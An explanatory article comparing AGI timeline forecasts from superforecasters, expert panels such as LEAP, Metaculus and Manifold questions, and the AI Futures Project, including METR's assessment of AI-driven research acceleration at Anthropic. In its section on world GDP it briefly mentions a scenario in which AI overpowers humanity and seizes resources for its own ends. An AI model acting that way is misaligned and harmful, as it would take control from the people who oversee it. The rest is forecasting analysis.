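This helps explain why superforecasters can sound much more sceptical than their AGI dates imply. The year 2450 is a date for something that the sceptics expected to follow AGI centuries later, if at all. We learn less from the project about AGI dates, because a 90% chance by 2100 is compatible with a median date of 2040 or 2075. The organisers also chose people because they disagreed about risk, so the sceptics may not have been typical superforecasters.

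#### A pilot study with METR

In 2025 the institute and METR ran a pilot study closer to the question of timing. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The study measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. That tripling would require effective compute to grow by as large a factor in two years as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

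The median chance was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When participants supposed that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects by 2027, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap fell from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

Nearly all of that change came from the superforecasters. A person who held both of their median forecasts couldn't consistently give the research result more than a 44% chance of happening, because otherwise it alone would push the overall chance of acceleration above 8%:

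0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

The superforecasters seem to have been cautious largely because they doubted that AI would become so good at research so soon. If it did, they expected roughly what the experts expected.

The experts' numbers are harder to interpret. It would be strange if such a striking result made almost no difference to them, unless they already considered it nearly certain. The median of only eight people's forecasts may have shifted by chance, and METR warns that some of the averages are fragile. The groups also didn't converge under every condition. When both groups supposed that an expert panel had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

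As in the previous project, the larger disagreement was about what would happen to society. The study covered four extreme events, including world energy use halving or doubling within a year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for every event, while the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even under the assumption that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided about that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to slow the consequences.

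### How the gap closed in LEAP

LEAP offers a better comparison than the XPT because far more people answer the same questions at the same time. The panel began in June 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Panelists receive a new survey every month. On most questions they give a median and a range, and they explain their reasoning in writing. Superforecasters write more than 100 words in 47% of their explanations, compared with 25% for experts.

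Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in the first three waves, but where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress. This was a weaker form of the pattern from 2022.

The gap between the two groups had disappeared by the eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists considered a commercially available AI system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system could cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In a footnote, the institute also describes the milestone as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, which sounds harder, but it presents the detailed version as the definition.

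Panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AGI existed. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it did.

| Forecast in April and May 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panellists agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Conditional median | 2050 | 2047 |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |
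| Longest software task with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |

The task lengths in the last two rows are how long a human expert would need. For the eight-hour tasks, the superforecasters' median was two years earlier than the experts' and nine years earlier than the public's, which was 2037.

A three-year difference in AGI dates is small compared with the median expert's range, which runs from a 25% chance by 2039 to a 75% chance by 2065. It is too small to conclude that superforecasters now reliably expect AGI earlier, but there is no sign of the 14-year gap in the other direction.

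#### Who moved?

Part of the change between 2022 and 2026 may come from differences in which experts were surveyed. The XPT's experts had mostly chosen to work on catastrophic risks, and they gave early dates. LEAP's experts include many economists and policy specialists, although the computer scientists on the panel make similar forecasts to the others. A less worried group of experts would have narrowed the gap even if no superforecaster had changed their forecast.

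However, the superforecasters' forecasts moved closer to the experts'. In the first and eighth waves, nine months apart, panellists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which closed roughly half of the gap. Todd found that they had underestimated recent AI progress more than experts had, so they also had more to correct.

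Superforecasters may still start from base rates, but good forecasters also revise their views when the evidence changes. After several years of fast progress, those revisions may affect their forecasts more than the base rates do.

Although the superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than the experts did, they still expected slightly less impact. That fits the two earlier projects, where the deeper disagreement was about what powerful AI would do to the world. But superforecasters no longer always give lower probabilities of harm. In the next wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave 62%. An event of that size is far smaller than the catastrophes in the 2023 project.

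### What the 2050 date leaves out

The LEAP dates are medians conditional on the panel recognising AGI before 2100, so the experts' date of 2050 excludes the 20% chance they gave that it would not.

To put it back in, let G(t) be the chance that the panel recognises AGI by year t, assuming that it does so before 2100. The overall chance is then

F(t) = 0.8 × G(t)

F(t) reaches 50% when G(t) reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, so the ordinary median date is the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast. For the experts, that date is halfway between the 50% date of 2050 and the 75% date of 2065, or roughly 2057.

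| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

If the superforecasters' forecast has the same shape as the experts' but is three years earlier, their ordinary median date is about 2054. The two groups are still three years apart, but both are now further from the Metaculus median of 2033.

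This calculation treats the panel as if it were one person, which it isn't. The median chance of 80% and the median date of 2050 may come from different people, and the two needn't fit together. Suppose a panel has three members:

- Ana gives a 40% chance before 2100, with a conditional median of 2040.
- Ben gives 80%, with a conditional median of 2060.
- Carla gives 100%, with a conditional median of 2050.

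The group medians are 80% and 2050, as in LEAP, so the calculation above would give about 2057. But Ana has no ordinary median date before 2100, Ben's is about 2067 if his forecast has a similar shape, and Carla's is 2050. The middle one is Ben's, ten years later than the calculated date. The error could also go the other way. This matters in LEAP because its experts disagree so much. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between panellists made up about half of the variation in the first three waves' forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty made up the rest. The reliable way to get the group's ordinary median date is to calculate each person's first.

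#### Forecasting what other panellists will say

Also, the LEAP date is when forecasters expect most of the panel to agree that AGI exists, which could be years after AGI arrives if people argue about whether a system meets the definition. A vote is a practical way to settle the question, but it means forecasters have to predict how their colleagues will vote as well as how the technology will develop.

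An earlier LEAP question caused confusion for a similar reason. Panellists forecast what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the average answer of 23% as the chance of rapid progress. The writer titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that someone who is certain progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its wording, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this particular problem because panellists gave the probability that a majority would agree, rather than predicting what percentage would.

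Superforecasters and experts were predicting the same vote, so a delay between AGI's arrival and a majority agreeing that it has arrived can't easily explain the difference between them. The delay matters more when LEAP is compared with ESPAI. The adjusted LEAP dates, about 2057 for experts and 2054 for superforecasters, are later than the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. They should have been earlier, because LEAP's forecasts are more recent and its milestone is easier, leaving out physical work and allowing AI to cost more than people. To bring the LEAP dates back to 2047, experts would have to expect a delay of about ten years, and superforecasters about seven. Both LEAP dates are earlier than the researchers' date of 2116 for full automation of labour, so there is no exception on that measure.

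## Why do some forecasting-platform questions give later dates than researcher surveys?

Forecasting platforms usually give earlier dates than researchers, but a few of their questions have later ones. In February 2026, the Metaculus median for the first year of 30% growth in world GDP was October 2059. That is 12 years after the ESPAI date for HLMI (2047) but 57 years before the same survey's date for full automation of labour (2116), so it is an exception only when compared with the HLMI date.

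Metaculus's main questions about AI itself now have median dates before 2047. There was probably a real exception to the usual order in late 2020, when the site's best-known AGI question had a median of about 2070, roughly ten years later than researchers gave in surveys from that period.

### Four questions, from lenient to strict

Metaculus has two questions about general AI, which are easy to mix up. The more lenient one, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in January 2020. Its Metaculus web address still describes the system simply as an "artificial general intelligence", without the "weakly". To count, a single system must do four things:

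- pass a fairly easy Turing test, like those in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition;
- pass the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to;
- do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms.

According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the tasks were meant to be easy for a typical college graduate.

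The stricter question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), followed in August of that year. This is the one that people usually mean by the Metaculus forecast for AGI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where people trade with play money, gives the criteria in full. One system must be able to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it;
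- put together a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, given suitable robot hardware and written instructions;
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large test of knowledge that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.

The system must also be integrated enough to explain its answers or report on its progress with the car, so merely bundling four specialised programs together wouldn't qualify.

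Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) has a more demanding milestone, which Longterm Wiki summarises as AI that can compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years. The strictest of the four questions concerns the first year in which the world's real GDP is more than 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, and doesn't mention AI. Recovery from a slump doesn't count, because GDP is compared with its previous peak.

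| Metaculus question | Median in July 2025 | Median in 2026 | Forecasters in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 2027 | September 2027 (second half of the year) | About 1,800 |
| First general AI system | 2033 | November 2030 (second half of the year) | About 1,900 |
| Transformative AI | June 2037 | May 2040 (February) | 169 |
| World GDP 30% above its previous peak | October 2050 | October 2059 (February) | 114 |

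*When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* gives the July 2025 medians for the two general AI questions. The four medians, all from one platform in the same month, ranged from 2027 to 2050. That 23-year spread is larger than the 14-year gap between researchers and the main Metaculus question, so comparisons between platforms and researchers can vary widely depending on the question chosen.

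Metaculus's latest forecasts for general AI also give earlier dates than its forecasts from the start of 2026. The forecast on its main AGI question is November 2030, about 16 years earlier than the date from the 2023 survey.

### Why world GDP is a poor stand-in for AGI

Only the GDP question has a later median than the researchers' date for HLMI, and even its 2059 date is earlier than the 2073 date AI Impacts got by combining the two ESPAI milestones. Those milestones concern only what machines can do. For GDP to grow by 30% in a year, businesses would also have to use the machines on an enormous scale, and nothing else could be limiting production.

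The GDP question requires economic growth to actually speed up, whereas Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI does not. Her definition, which the Metaculus user nostramus quotes in the background to another question, covers software that would raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30% if people used it everywhere it would be profitable. AI could meet this definition while the economy grew at its ordinary rate, because regulation or companies' slowness to change limited its use.

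Forecasters expect AI capabilities to advance much faster than the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares forecasts from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but US economic growth of only 2.5% a year. Even in a scenario in which AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks, experts expected growth of around 4%. This caution about growth looks justified so far. Todd found in October 2026 that AI had exceeded most forecasts of its capabilities without any large effect on GDP or employment.

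GDP could also fail to reflect the arrival of powerful AI. A commenter on Samotsvety's forecasts pointed out that GDP might collapse if AI overpowered humanity and took the available resources for its own ends. The commenter preferred a question about the first year in which world energy use exceeds 130% of its level in every earlier year, since a machine economy would still need energy.

#### A long delay, or no boom at all?

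Metaculus forecasters predict a much shorter interval between AGI and the GDP jump than their separate date forecasts suggest. In February 2026, the median dates for the first general AI system and for the GDP jump were about 26 years apart. But Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* had a median of 3.35 years in July 2026 for the time between AGI and the first year in which GDP is 25% above every previous year.

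The two forecasts fit together if many people doubt that the boom will ever happen. In October 2025, Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) showed a 58% chance of at least one year of 30% growth in the 15 years after human-level AI. Suppose, to keep things simple, that such growth either follows human-level AI at once, with a probability of 58%, or never comes. If A(t) is the chance that human-level AI exists by year t, the chance of a boom by then is

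B(t) = 0.58 × A(t)

B(t) reaches 50% only when A(t) reaches 0.5 / 0.58, or about 86%. The GDP question's median therefore falls near the 86% date for AI rather than the 50% date. In the same month, forecasters gave the first general AI system a 50% chance of arriving by June 2033 and a 75% chance by June 2045. A smooth curve through those two dates reaches 86% in about 2061. The median for the GDP jump was earlier, at January 2055, so doubt about whether a boom will happen is more than enough to explain the late date, even with no delay between AI and the boom.

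This calculation is rough, since "human-level AI" and "the first general AI system" differ slightly, and the economy could boom without either. But it suggests that the GDP question's median is weak evidence of when forecasters expect AGI. They could come to expect AGI several years earlier and still have a GDP median in the 2050s, as long as they doubted that the growth would follow.

#### Forecasts that contradict each other

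The economic questions attract few forecasters, and their answers conflict. In August 2026, Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be* had a median of 11.3% for the fastest year of growth this century, with a 75% chance that the figure would be below 28.9%. This implies less than a 25% chance of a year with 30% growth this century, but the GDP date question had given a 50% chance of one by October 2059.

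Forecasts for a single deadline also disagree. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet that the world economy will not grow by more than 30% in any year before 2043. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* gave him about an 84% chance of winning, which implies about a 16% chance of such growth. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* put that chance at 45%.

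In June 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) was December 2052, two years after the median for a year of 30% growth. This is odd, because one year at 30% and nine at an ordinary 3% already give an average of about 5.4%. Slightly faster growth in the years around the boom would take the average past 6%, and it could also pass 6% without a 30% year. Only 36 people had forecast on the 6% question.

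The GDP question is only an apparent exception. It covers a harder milestone than HLMI, and the platform's own forecasts are inconsistent about whether the event is likely this century.

### How a list of conditions delays a date

Questions with several conditions settle only when AI has met the last of them. Suppose that a question has three conditions and that each has a 50% chance of being met by 2030. If the three are independent, the chance that AI meets all of them by then is

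0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or 12.5%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that AI meets either all three or none, the chance is 50%. The real figure should fall between these limits. Progress in AI tends to be general, which makes a system that passes one test more likely to pass the others, but assembling a model car depends partly on advances in robotics that do little for an exam score.

Requiring several conditions can make a question's median date much later. If three conditions are independent and equally likely, the median is the date by which each has about a 79% chance of being met, because 0.79³ is roughly 0.5. If the forecast for each condition were as spread out as the Metaculus forecast for general AI in June 2026, in which the 50% and 75% dates were more than eight years apart, the median would be about a decade later than for one condition alone.

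Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in business, counted three of the weakly general AI question's four conditions as met. GPT-3 had passed the Winograd test, GPT-4 had reached the required SAT score and GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. In June 2026, the Metaculus median for meeting all four conditions was still two years away, in June 2028.

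The game alone doesn't seem hard enough to explain such a long wait. In November 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) had a median of April 2026 for AI that could learn the game in under half an hour. The median for weakly general AI was about 18 months later, although that question allows up to 100 hours of play. The requirement for one unified system probably explains some of the difference, since Mollick's three passes came from three different models. Someone also has to run the test. AI companies make no money from an old video game, and a capable model could go untested on it for a long time.

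Forecasts about superintelligence suggest a similar problem with the stricter question. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence about 33 months after weakly general AI. Adding that interval to the median date for weakly general AI gives mid-2030, three years before the median for the first general AI system. Adding medians tends to give too early a date, and far fewer people had forecast the interval. Still, it would be strange for superintelligence to arrive before an AI that can pass a Turing test and build a model car. Perhaps many forecasters expect the stricter question to resolve long after AI has become extremely capable, because AI will lack robotic skill or nobody will be willing to stage the tests.

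#### Does a list explain why platforms can be later than researchers?

A consistent forecaster would give a later date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone used in the researcher surveys, than for any Metaculus question. HLMI covers every task, including building model cars, so it includes many more tasks than any Metaculus question.

But a researcher who hears "every task" might picture HLMI as one very intelligent machine, rather than a list of tasks, and estimate when it will arrive. A Metaculus forecaster can see four separate conditions and look for the hardest. This difference may also explain why ESPAI respondents who first considered particular occupations gave such late dates. If so, researchers would give later dates for HLMI after considering a list of its hardest tasks, but nobody seems to have tried this with the HLMI question itself.

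#### Demonstration, publication and judgement

The strict question is about when developers have devised, tested and publicly announced a system, so forecasters also have to allow for the time between building it and announcing it. A company that kept its best model to itself would delay the date, even if the model could meet all four conditions.

The rules limit this delay in two ways. The question can settle without a full demonstration, on a credible statement from the developers or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The official date is when the public first heard about the system and what it could do, even if the judges decide years later. LEAP's AGI question has no such rule about dating, so a long argument among its panellists would make the date later.

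Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which grades the 2016 ESPAI forecasts of 32 milestones, calls it hard and subjective to decide when AI first achieved something. Manifold has a further problem because the trader who writes a question usually also decides the answer. After the creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, traders had to discuss which other question's rules to adopt. Someone who expects a strict judge should forecast a later date than someone with the same views on AI who expects a lenient one.

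Together, these delays might add months or perhaps a year or two to a forecast. They can't explain a gap of decades.

### When the published year is a mean

Manifold's copy of the strict question has the same criteria as the original but gives later dates. In April 2026 it displayed an expected year of 2036.38, about three years later than the Metaculus median. A year earlier, it had displayed 2036.04, while the Metaculus median in February 2025 was April 2030. Manifold's traders seem more sceptical about AGI.

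Manifold calculates an expected year as a mean, multiplying each possible year by its probability and adding up the results. A small chance of AGI many decades from now makes the mean later without affecting the median.

A *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, is a convenient way to describe such a forecast. If the median wait is m years and σ measures how spread out the forecast is, then

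mean wait = m × e^(σ²/2)

If a lognormal forecast has a median of 7 years and σ = 1, its mean is 7 × e^0.5, or about 11.5 years. A site that displayed the mean would show a date about four and a half years later than one that displayed the median, even if users of both sites made the same forecasts.

The same formula gives an approximate mean for Metaculus. In June 2026 the median for the first general AI system was February 2033, 6.7 years away, and forecasters gave a 75% chance by June 2041. A lognormal distribution with σ of about 1.2 fits both dates, which gives

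6.7 × e^(1.2²/2) ≈ 13.8 years

or about 2040. Manifold's range of possible years ends in 2100, and treating anything later as 2100 would bring the Metaculus mean down to about 2039. That is still later than Manifold's 2036. Once the statistics match, Manifold's traders look no more sceptical than Metaculus forecasters and may even expect AGI slightly earlier. Only 23 people had traded on Manifold's copy, so the remaining difference doesn't mean much.

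AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* makes the influence of late dates easier to see. It collects forecasts from both platforms, and in June 2026 it listed these chances of AGI:

| AGI before | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 32% |
| 2030 | 55% |
| 2035 | 72% |
| 2046 | 84% |

The median is in 2029. If we spread the probability evenly within each period, and the last 16% evenly between 2046 and 2100, the mean is about 2037. About two-thirds of the average wait comes from that last 16%. The result is approximate because the figures come from separate questions and aren't fully consistent. For example, AI Digest gives an 80% chance before 2039 but 78% before 2040.

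Using the mean could also create a false exception to the usual order. In July 2025, the transformative AI question had a median of June 2037, ten years before the researchers' median of 2047 for HLMI. But the forecast was very spread out, with a 75th percentile of May 2059 and an 11% chance of a date after 2100. A lognormal distribution that fits the median and the 75th percentile has a mean of about 2065. Comparing that mean with the researchers' median would make it look as if Metaculus forecasters expected transformative AI 18 years after researchers expected HLMI.

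### The forecast that was 50 years away

A well-known claim is that Metaculus's AGI forecast was still 50 years away in 2020. That implies a date of about 2070, which would be later than the 2061 median for HLMI in the 2016 ESPAI survey and the 2060 median in Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues' 2019 survey. The 2019 survey is the better comparison because it is closer in time. Whether this was an exception depends on which Metaculus question the claim refers to and which statistic it uses.

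80,000 Hours makes the claim, but it calls the 50-year figure a median in the text of its review and a mean in a chart caption. According to the caption, the estimate fell from 50 years to five in four years.

The figure doesn't fit the weakly general AI question, whose forecast in early 2020 was 2050, only 30 years away, according to The Decoder. The stricter question didn't open until August 2020, but the review's description of the criteria includes robotics, which only the stricter question requires. The dates in the caption also fit the stricter question. Its median in February 2025 was April 2030, about five years away, and four years earlier, in early 2021, the question had been open for a few months.

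"Mean" in the caption is probably an error for "median". In February 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the date would be after April 2038, so the mean must have been well over five years away. The final figure is therefore clearly a median, and the 50-year figure presumably is too. If 50 years were the mean wait, the median could be only about 30 years, or 2050, and the forecast would no longer be an exception.

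In late 2020 or early 2021, Metaculus forecasters probably gave a later date than AI researchers had given in 2016 and 2019. The exception is stronger because the Metaculus criteria are easier to meet than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone in the researcher surveys, and an easier milestone should be reached sooner. On Metaculus's more lenient question, forecasters already gave an earlier date than researchers.

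| When | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | HLMI or similar, nearest researcher survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open | 2060 |
| Late 2020 or early 2021 | — | About 2070 | 2060 |
| First half of 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | 2060 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | 2060 |
| First half of 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 | 2047 |
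| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 2047 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 2047 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 2047 |

The usual order between researchers and the main Metaculus question is therefore recent. In early 2022 the two dates were only about three years apart. The large gap opened over the following year, when Metaculus forecasters moved their date about 25 years earlier and researchers moved theirs 13 years earlier.

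In 2020, people who chose to forecast AGI on Metaculus apparently gave later dates than researchers did, which makes a simple selection explanation less convincing. Selection could still explain the forecasts if the membership changed over time. The weakly general AI question had about 20 forecasters at the start and 747 when The Decoder reported on it in 2023. People who joined because recent models had impressed them could have moved the median even if no earlier forecaster had changed their mind.

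Early medians on the site also weren't very stable. The forecast for weakly general AI fell to about 2032 in the second half of 2020, rose to about 2047 by October 2021, then dropped again. The stricter question may have been just as volatile in its first months, so the exact size of the 2020 gap deserves little weight.

### A move in the other direction

The median date on Metaculus's main AGI question moved later again during 2025. 80,000 Hours puts the shift at two years between early 2025 and February 2026, but its size depends heavily on the starting month. The median was January 2032 in December 2024, April 2030 in February 2025 and June 2033 in October 2025. By October it had therefore moved about a year and a half later since December, but more than three years later since February. It stayed much earlier than the researchers' median throughout.

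Other forecasters also moved their dates later between 2025 and 2026. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which tracks forecasts for the automation of most cognitive work, lists Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford among them. But everyone in the comparison who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

Metaculus was slower to change. Its median date for the first general AI system was still February 2033 in June and reached November 2030 only in the second half of the year. Many of the 1,900 people who have forecast on this question may rarely return to it, so a platform's forecast can also be months out of date.

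## Do people inside AI companies always give earlier dates than outsiders?

A handful of executives give the earliest dates from AI companies, and their employees may not agree with them. In 2025, LEAP found that people in the AI industry made similar forecasts to computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. Some outsiders now expect advanced AI sooner than company leaders do. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, before OpenAI's goal for an automated researcher.

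### LEAP's comparison of professions

LEAP's 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute compared every pair of groups on the 68 forecasts in the first three waves that clearly implied more or less AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. Murphy and colleagues concluded that the professions did not differ systematically.

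Even if the groups agreed perfectly, about 20 comparisons would look significant by chance. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of 32 or more would be about 1%. But they aren't independent, because the same people answered many questions and each group appears in three of the six pairs, so a few unusually optimistic economists could produce many false differences at once. The result is consistent with no real differences or a few small ones.

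The comparison could also have missed real differences. On whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave more than an 81% chance and another quarter gave less than 30%. This suggests a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. For a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the averages of two groups of 76, the true difference would have to be about

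2.8 × 30 × √(1/76 + 1/76) ≈ 14 percentage points

LEAP is therefore good evidence against large gaps between professions, but not against moderate ones.

The test is much weaker evidence about the leading AI companies, because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 gave chances 20 percentage points higher than the rest of the industry group, they would raise the group's average by only about 5 points, which the test would probably not detect. LEAP's 2026 median of 2050 for AGI pools all the experts, so it doesn't show whether people at these companies give earlier dates.

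### Do employees share their leaders' dates?

The median LEAP expert forecast that white-collar employment would grow by 2% by 2030, while Dario Amodei had said AI could push overall unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Industry respondents mostly answered like the other experts, so early dates don't seem typical of people who work in AI. That makes sense, because engineers can take well-paid jobs at AI companies without believing that AGI is near, while founders have usually bet their careers on it.

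At Anthropic, however, high expectations seem to extend beyond Amodei. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that staff informally estimate that internal models speed up their work about 12-fold. She also cites the filing for the company's share sale, in which Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is AI progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly responsible for the increase. Neither statement gives a date for AGI, but people who think AI has sped them up that much are unlikely to expect AGI to take decades.

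Anthropic has also been more cautious in public than in private. Its public risk report in August 2026 put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read the private version and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

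If Anthropic exaggerated AI progress whenever it could, the public version should have been the more dramatic one. But Anthropic, like Google, has less reason to exaggerate in a safety report than in an interview. An anonymous survey of staff at the leading companies, using one definition of AGI, would show much more directly whether staff in general expect AGI early or only the people who speak for the companies do.

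### What METR found at Anthropic

The outsiders who moved their dates in November 2026 were mostly responding to an investigation by METR. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

METR relied publicly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised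 by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI still couldn't make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

The estimate depends heavily on how the analysis is done. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

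Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

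### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR), AI that a company would value more than the best human researchers. This is narrower than AGI because an SAR doesn't need to be able to run a hospital or repair a roof.

The group had already been moving its dates earlier. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder, the equivalent milestone for software engineering, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). He now thought that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and a new Anthropic model had impressed him. The group's dates then hardly changed until August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

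In November, everyone in the group came to think that even an SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues took METR's findings to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. One way to get this number is to start with METR's 1.9 and credit AI with 80% of the extra 0.9:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. The new estimate put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

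The group then used several methods to estimate when an SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speedup from each gain on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
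| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's trajectories that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

Most of the methods give 2027, but several rely on data from the same company, so they aren't independent. If METR overestimated Anthropic's acceleration, several of these dates would be too early.

The February date deserves less weight than the others. The group's model produces many possible trajectories, and the group discarded those that didn't match METR's estimate. But the model had given such a fast acceleration a very low probability, so the remaining trajectories depend on unusual assumptions. The model may also be wrong. The group investigated why it had missed the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion. When the group also required the trajectories to match a smaller, 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the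 date moved later.

#### If nobody deliberately slows down

The forecast assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. That is a significant assumption, because the group itself wants companies to pause and Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September. Suppose an SAR has a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it beyond that. The overall chance is then

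0.65 × 0.75 ≈ 49%

In this example, the ordinary median date would be in 2028 or later even though an SAR was likely in 2027 without a slowdown.

### Is this earlier than the companies' own dates?

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The AI Futures Project gives an earlier date for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which is probably harder to build because a company could automate much of a researcher's job without matching the world's best researchers. This makes the AI Futures Project look like a strong exception to the usual order.

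But OpenAI announced its goal in October 2025, 13 months before the group's forecast. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was still late 2029, well after OpenAI's date, even though automating coding is probably easier than automating all of AI research. The apparent exception therefore comes from comparing an old goal with a new forecast. Among dates given at about the same time, the company's was earlier, as usual.

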